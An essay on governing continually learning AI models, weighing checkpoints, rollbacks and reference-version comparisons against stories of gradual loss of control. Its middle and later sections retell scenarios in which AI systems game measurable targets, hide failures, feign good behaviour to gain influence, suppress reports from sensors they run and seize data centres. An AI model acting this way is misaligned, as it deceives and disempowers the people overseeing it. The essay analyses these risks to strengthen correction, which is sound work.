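Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that many AI rules treat a model as a finished product. Some provisions of the EU AI Act and of California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of what a model can do. If models gain abilities while in use, that measure becomes less reliable and audits done before release go out of date.

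Continual learning also makes responsibility harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to understand or prevent it. Some experts want rules for AI companies' conduct instead of for individual models, but Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken these too, because important changes would happen after the model had left the company.

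He is right about rules that rely on a single test or measurement at release. But the FDA's plans and the EU's exception for planned changes show that a regulator can also approve a process of change. Rapid checkpointing would fit that approach fairly well, since every checkpoint is fixed and an inspector could request and test it. The approach would work less well for a million personal copies that nobody has examined. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might then monitor individual copies, with some loss of privacy, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. The second option seems more practical, because there are few developers and they could build in the limits.

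Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept much of the criticism but want to supplement rules for models, not replace them. They point out that better tools or more computing time can already make a frozen model considerably more capable than it was when its developer tested it. They therefore recommend monitoring after release, and rules for the companies, the systems built on models and the cloud services that run them. They think much about continual learning will depend on how developers implement it.

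### Which safeguards would survive competition?

A safeguard that slows a developer down is at risk whenever a rival does without it. The table gives a judgment for each measure.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main cost | Would competition erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled snapshots and version histories | In use for checkpoints and prompts; tested for agents' memory in *ChronoMem* | Storage and upkeep | Unlikely, because engineers need them for ordinary debugging |
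| Comparison with a fixed reference version | Tested in *ContinualDrive* | Running and grading two versions | Partly; a company can reset the reference too often |
| Gates on releases | In use at Cursor and LinkedIn | Hours or days per update | The gate would probably stay, with looser limits |
| Gates on learning and automatic pauses | Proposed | Lost lessons and false alarms | Yes, if they often interrupt improvement |
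| Records linking changes to sources | Proposed by Qiu | Storage and privacy | Partly; detailed records would go first |
| Limits on memory edits | Tested in *EMMA* | Slower learning | Partly |
| Provable limits on weights | Tested on small networks and single layers | Less room to learn; longer training | Yes, unless customers or regulators want the guarantee |
| Trajectory testing | Proposed | Weeks of simulation and grading | Yes, because it delays a release |
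| Named decision-maker, thresholds, rehearsals | Proposed here for learning systems; incident manuals already assign responsibility | Staff time and some unnecessary rollbacks | Thresholds most of all |

Measures to keep a model correctable are most likely to last if they also help the business. A company saves old checkpoints because its engineers want them, and it prefers readable notes partly because they make an agent easier to debug. Fast measures are also more likely to last. A trajectory test that takes weeks can't fit into a release cycle of a few hours, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to run it only on occasional snapshots and release the rest without it.

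Outsiders may find it hard to see a safeguard erode, because a company can weaken it while leaving it in place. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less. The company says this doesn't weaken the safeguards, and a monitor that raises constant false alarms does need tuning. But someone who wanted to speed up the work would also begin by reducing interruptions, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

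Rules that apply to every company reduce this pressure, since no company loses ground by following them. But industry groups worry about competitors under other rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools or cede American leadership in medical AI to foreign rivals.

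Regulators can also give companies a commercial reason to adopt safeguards. A device maker with an approved change plan can release a planned update without a new submission, while one without a plan may have to wait for another review. If regulators applied a similar rule to learning models, a company that could prove its updates stayed within agreed limits might reach the market sooner than one that couldn't.

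## Does keeping old versions answer the stories of gradual loss of control?

A company that keeps its old checkpoints and tests its updates can usually correct its own model, but several AI researchers doubt that this will be enough. They describe futures in which people hand over more and more work to AI systems, each step looks reasonable at the time, and after some years nobody can take the work back. If they are right, the Bing, GPT-4o and Grok corrections happened in an early period when correction was still easy.

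*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. The harm comes from many AI systems spread through society, so there is no obvious model to withdraw.

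### Where correction fails in the stories

The best-known story comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, or getting them to try to do what people want. In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the trouble starts with goals that are easy to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The AI could do this by improving policing, but also by hiding the force's failures and discouraging complaints.

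For a while people notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, this becomes too hard, so people give that job to AI as well, which again optimizes for something measurable. Millions of systems, all optimizing for simple targets, then get in the way of large reforms. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would feel uneasy, but they would also be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

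In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training doesn't remove them, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first they make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears, and people deal with the failure. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a cyberattack then sets off a few failures, which spread. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems are still there, and people probably can't get rid of them.

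Christiano wrote another story in 2021, in which society is much more careful and repeatedly corrects its AI systems. When AI advisers put their clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, people change the training so that fraud discovered later counts heavily against the adviser. After a factory colludes with its auditors, people audit the auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while reports from the city look fine, so people add satellites and other sensors, and this correction works, as the other two did.

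By the end, however, AI systems build the sensors and carry out the investigations, and they have learned in training to prevent any report of trouble. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Earlier, people had understood enough to shut everything down, but no country could do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Finally, the machines seize the cameras and data centres, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene. Christiano didn't present this as the most likely future. For the story, he assumed that alignment was harder and society more competent than he expected.

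*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control even if AI had no hidden goals and its abilities never jumped suddenly. It starts from the view that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because they rely on people's work. A state funded by income tax needs its citizens to be able and willing to work. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to give them a say. The state could also use AI to influence its citizens, which would make it harder for them to organise.

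Kulveit and his co-authors write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. GideonF (2025) makes a related argument in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*. Even if every model worked as its developer intended and stopped when told to, people could still lose their influence because nobody with the power to stop the models had a reason to do it.

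### What correction needs at this scale

In a 2021 podcast interview, Filan asked Christiano why people couldn't simply take the work back from AI. Christiano gave two reasons. One is that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who dislike its effects have no comparable alternative, and agreeing to do without it might be a very hard coordination problem.

The other is that the AI systems could stop them. Christiano imagined 10 billion people alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, which by default would also run most of the militaries that matter. If nearly everyone doing the world's work opposes a reversal, it probably won't happen. He didn't expect much of a fight, though. By default, he pictured someone who is very rich on paper giving instructions, finding that nothing happens, and never learning who to hold responsible.

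Together, the stories suggest five conditions for correcting AI at the scale of a society:

| Condition | How old versions help | How the condition fails in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the failure | They can compare new behaviour with old | The measures look good, and AI runs the sensors |
| They can trace its cause | A release date narrows the search | Many systems interact in ways nobody follows |
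| They can restore an earlier system | The checkpoint still exists | Factories, laws and skills have changed around it |
| They have an acceptable alternative | The previous version may do for a while | Going back means falling behind rivals |
| No opponent can block the change | Hardly at all | Companies, states or the AI systems themselves resist |

Suppose one AI model plans food deliveries for a whole country, and version 9 starts to neglect small towns. Residents complain. Engineers find that version 8 doesn't have the fault, and they still have its checkpoint. But the warehouses now use robots that version 8 can't direct, and the people who used to plan deliveries by hand left years ago. Going back to version 8 would leave shelves empty for weeks. The government could order the rollback anyway, but the supermarkets earn more with version 9 and might persuade it not to.

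Here the old version serves its purpose. Residents can see the fault, and engineers can trace it and restore a model without it. The correction still fails because the country has no acceptable substitute for version 9 and someone with influence prefers to keep it.

The cost of going back also grows with the age of the version. Christiano estimated in the interview that progress in software makes the same AI work about twice as cheap each year. If that held, an organisation using a model t years old would pay

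2^t

times as much as a rival with the newest one. That is twice as much for a one-year-old model, 8 times as much after three years and 32 times after five. A company might pay double for a few weeks while it repaired a bad release. Very few could pay 32 times as much for long, so a fault that went back five years would probably stay in use.

Old versions help engineers trace faults, but only up to a point. Christiano explains in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it and its field quite well, but that AI may take over that work too. Engineers could then know that a problem began with version 9, but not why, or whether version 8 would be safe in a world that had changed since its release.

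### Do past corrections show that society can keep correcting?

A more hopeful reader could point out that when people have complained about bad versions, developers have withdrawn or repaired them, often within days. Companies have also learned from these episodes, as OpenAI did when it started testing for sycophancy. Perhaps this will continue, with each failure making the next one easier to handle.

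The record is real evidence, but it is short. If all of n attempts at correction have succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For three successes that is 63%, and for thirty it is about 10%. Even this assumes that future cases resemble past ones. The chatbots of 2023 to 2025 had obvious faults and could not resist correction, and their makers could restrict or suspend them without disrupting much else. The stories are about systems for which none of this is true.

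The record also includes only the failures that someone saw. If a developer's models acquire ten faults a year, and the developer removes the eight that users can notice, then after five years the model in use has ten faults that users cannot notice. The developer's record would show that every noticed fault was corrected, but it would omit the ten that remain. In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems make this worse, because when systems are rewarded for seeming well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.

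Keeping old versions partly answers these stories. A better test may reveal a fault that nobody can see today, and researchers can then run it on every saved checkpoint to find out when the fault first appeared. If someone invented a test for subtle manipulation in 2030, a developer with ten years of checkpoints could check them all in about a week. But people have to be able to judge what the test finds. In the 2021 story they eventually can't, and comparing two versions is of little use when nobody understands what either is doing.

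#### Drift across a line of versions

Successful corrections can also hide a slow change across releases. After OpenAI's rollback in April 2025, GPT-4o still had the milder flattery of its March version. If each new release starts from a slightly worse predecessor, a developer may undo every sudden fault and still end up with a model it never intended to build.

Comparing a model with a fixed reference version can catch this, provided the problem arose after the developer saved the reference. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls early choices about training data, rules and governance "foundational imprints" when they leave lasting traces in later models. For instance, some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in line with national rules, and their successors may inherit this behaviour. If the first model in a line has an imprint and its descendants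 inherit it, comparing them with the first model shows no change. A model from a different company or country would be a better reference.

A more serious difficulty is that the drift may happen outside the model. Suppose a hospital lets its AI system decide 5% of discharges without a doctor, and raises the share by five percentage points with each new release. After eleven more releases, the system decides 60%. Each version is at least as accurate as the last, so comparing it with the fixed reference version reveals no problem, even though fewer doctors still practise making these decisions.

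This is close to the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A hospital could detect it by tracking its reliance on the system as well as the system's accuracy, for example by having doctors decide a random tenth of cases alone. Researchers are in the early stages of developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. If the hospital found that its doctors had lost the skill, restoring an old checkpoint wouldn't bring it back.

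#### The missing warnings

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes another problem with successful correction. Protection against a large-scale failure may be expensive and the danger is hard to judge in advance, so society may not act without a clear warning. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would give them that warning.

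Whether this is a reason for concern depends on where large failures come from. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 small failures a year, 1% of these grow into medium ones, and 1% of the medium ones grow into disasters. That makes ten medium failures a year and one disaster every ten years. If developers catch 95% of the small failures before they can grow, both the disasters and the medium failures that warn of them become 20 times rarer, with one medium failure every two years and one disaster every 200 years.

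Early correction does nothing to prevent a second kind of disaster, which doesn't grow out of small failures. For example, many automated systems might break down together. If such a disaster happens about once in 20 years, early correction would reduce the number of medium failures society sees before the first one from about 200 to about ten. Society might then reasonably conclude that its methods were working. Christiano's warning applies to this second kind of disaster.

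It would be far better to learn more from small failures, much as aviation authorities do by collecting reports of near misses, than to let medium-sized failures happen on purpose. Developers could publicly report each rollback, with its cause and an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had noticed the problem. OpenAI partly did this in its account of the GPT-4o update.

A rollback also has the advantage of being more visible than a patch. Users notice when a version disappears and ask why, whereas a developer can patch a model without anyone outside knowing. But even well-publicised small failures may not persuade a government to pay for large precautions, because the connection between a flattering chatbot and a collapse of the power supply isn't obvious without an argument.

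### One shared version or many diverging copies?

These stories contain little about versions, but they seem to imply a trade-off. If everyone uses the same checkpoint, its developer can withdraw it from everyone at once, but it can also fail everywhere at once because every copy has the same weaknesses. If each organisation's copy has diverged from the others, a single shock is less likely to make them all fail, but nobody can repair them all at once.

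Suppose 1,000 power companies use AI to balance supply and demand, and any given system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a year. The expected number of failures is ten a year however the companies arrange things. What changes is how the failures are spread:

- **One shared version, with one shared weakness.** In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens. In the other year all 1,000 systems fail.
- **Fully independent copies.** About ten fail every year, and almost never more than 25.

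If the country can cope with 50 failures at a time, independent copies protect it from collapse but leave it with constant small repairs. The shared version goes for long periods without failing, but it carries a small chance of ruin. Most people who compared the two over a few decades would see no failures from the shared version, so it would look like the safer choice.

Real copies would not be fully independent, because most would probably start from the same few models and learn from similar users. A weakness in the original could therefore survive in all of them, and they could fail together even though they differ too much for one rollback to repair them all. Giving each copy its own notes or small added weights on top of a shared frozen model would avoid some of this, because the developer could still replace the frozen model for everyone.

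A rollback may also be too slow. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. In Christiano's sudden ending, each failure pushes other systems into conditions they were not trained for, and frightened people make things worse. If this happened within minutes or hours, a rollback would come too late unless software started it automatically. If the systems are failing because of influence-seeking behavior, the previous version may behave the same way.

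A country could reduce the danger by dividing its essential services among several developers' models and keeping some on the previous version, so that the fallback is already running when the main system fails. But some hospitals and power companies would then always have a worse system than they could have had. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand a cascade without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines, and he expects that effort to be very expensive.

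### How continual updating would bring the danger forward

Continual updating would make faults harder to notice, trace and reverse, so correction could start to fail before AI systems were powerful enough to resist it. Christiano's stories depend on very capable AI, but a society that couldn't tell which of its million diverging copies had a fault, or when the fault began, could get into similar trouble with weaker systems.

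Continual updating would also make alternatives less acceptable, and sooner. Suppose a law firm's assistant has learned from its work for three years. If the lessons are stored in notes, the firm can move them to an older model or a rival's. If they are in the weights, any replacement would lack that knowledge of the firm's clients, however capable it was in general. The firm could be locked in within a year or two, even if many good models were available. If most firms were in that position, a government that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would face opposition from nearly all the model's users.

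Users attached to a model that has adapted to them would add to this opposition, and so might the model itself if it had picked up a goal such as lasting influence. A system that quickly learned to avoid whatever annoyed people might also lose its minor faults before anyone recorded them, so engineers and regulators could not learn from these small warnings.

There may be little time for correction under either approach. Christiano guessed in 2021 that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human work obsolete. If developers released a new version every four months, they would release 3 to 15 in that period, and each would be a chance to compare, object and go back. If they saved a new checkpoint every five hours, they would produce about 1,750 to 8,800. But courts, parliaments and safety institutes would still have only one to five years,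 and checkpoints that nobody has time to examine would give them no extra chance to correct anything.

This applies mainly to models that learn by changing their weights. Learning stored in readable notes would pose much less of a problem, as long as people kept reading them.

### What critics of the stories answer

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that if people lose power gradually, they will have time to study the process as it happens and, with help from powerful AI, respond much better than they could today. In the extreme case where everyone is losing power, everyone also has a strong reason to stop it. A sudden seizure of power gives people no such chance to study and respond, so Davidson thinks work on that danger is more urgent. He called his notes very rough, having written them after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

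Davidson also doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for long. During a slow decline, millions of AI systems far faster than people would be working on alignment. If they were fairly well aligned, they would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, but that would be the familiar scenario in which AI seizes power. He thinks a slow decline is most plausible as a loss of power by most people to the few who own and control AI. He guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment had been solved was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

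This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could correct the systems. A few heads of government and company leaders with honest AI advisers could probably see the problem, and they are few enough to make a deal. But if a small group owned the systems and benefited from them, it could correct them and would also have good reason to block corrections that other people wanted.

Kulveit replied that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in what is taxed or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI tried to use their power and were executed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully partly because of such examples. On this view, people would notice that they were losing control, because there would be open conflict.

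The two sides also disagree about whether better AI would solve the problem. In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a critic expected that giving people AI systems that were loyal and open to correction would largely solve it. A co-author of the original paper replied that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might fail to solve important collective action problems. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, lists leaving the problem to future aligned AI as one of the common ways researchers avoid the argument.

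Rolling back one developer's model may not end a harm that competition rewards, because this is a collective action problem. The developer can withdraw a model that manipulates its users, but if manipulation wins customers, those users may move to a rival's model that does it too. Similarly, a chief executive can close a department to end harm that only it is doing, but if the company does the harm to keep up with competitors who do the same, closing the department only gives them its business.

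Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 companies and several groups of countries compete. AI that plays down the dangers sells well because people prefer not to hear about them. Honest AI remains available, and careful studies show that the popular systems reason worse about the future, but most people dismiss the studies as attacks on their way of life. Those who take the studies seriously use less AI and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Too few influential people want a correction, even though all the evidence needed for one exists.

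Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled professionals.

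Protest would help with visibility, since a general strike is hard to overlook. It could also supply the pressure that Christiano fears will be missing if small failures never grow. But the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Jedlička expects some people to take the other side. Employees of AI companies and firms that depend on them could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with considerable money and political power. People would then be blocking the correction, and the conflict could begin long before any AI system resisted.

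His most useful point for correction may be that countries will adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union's labour protections and China's political controls could lead to different results from the American approach. A country that kept more people in its hospitals, courts and factories would preserve a working alternative to full automation, and others could compare their results with it, much as a developer compares a new model with an old one. Christiano accepts that some states might slow down, but he expects them to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily. If he is right, the alternative would disappear at about the time other countries began to need it.
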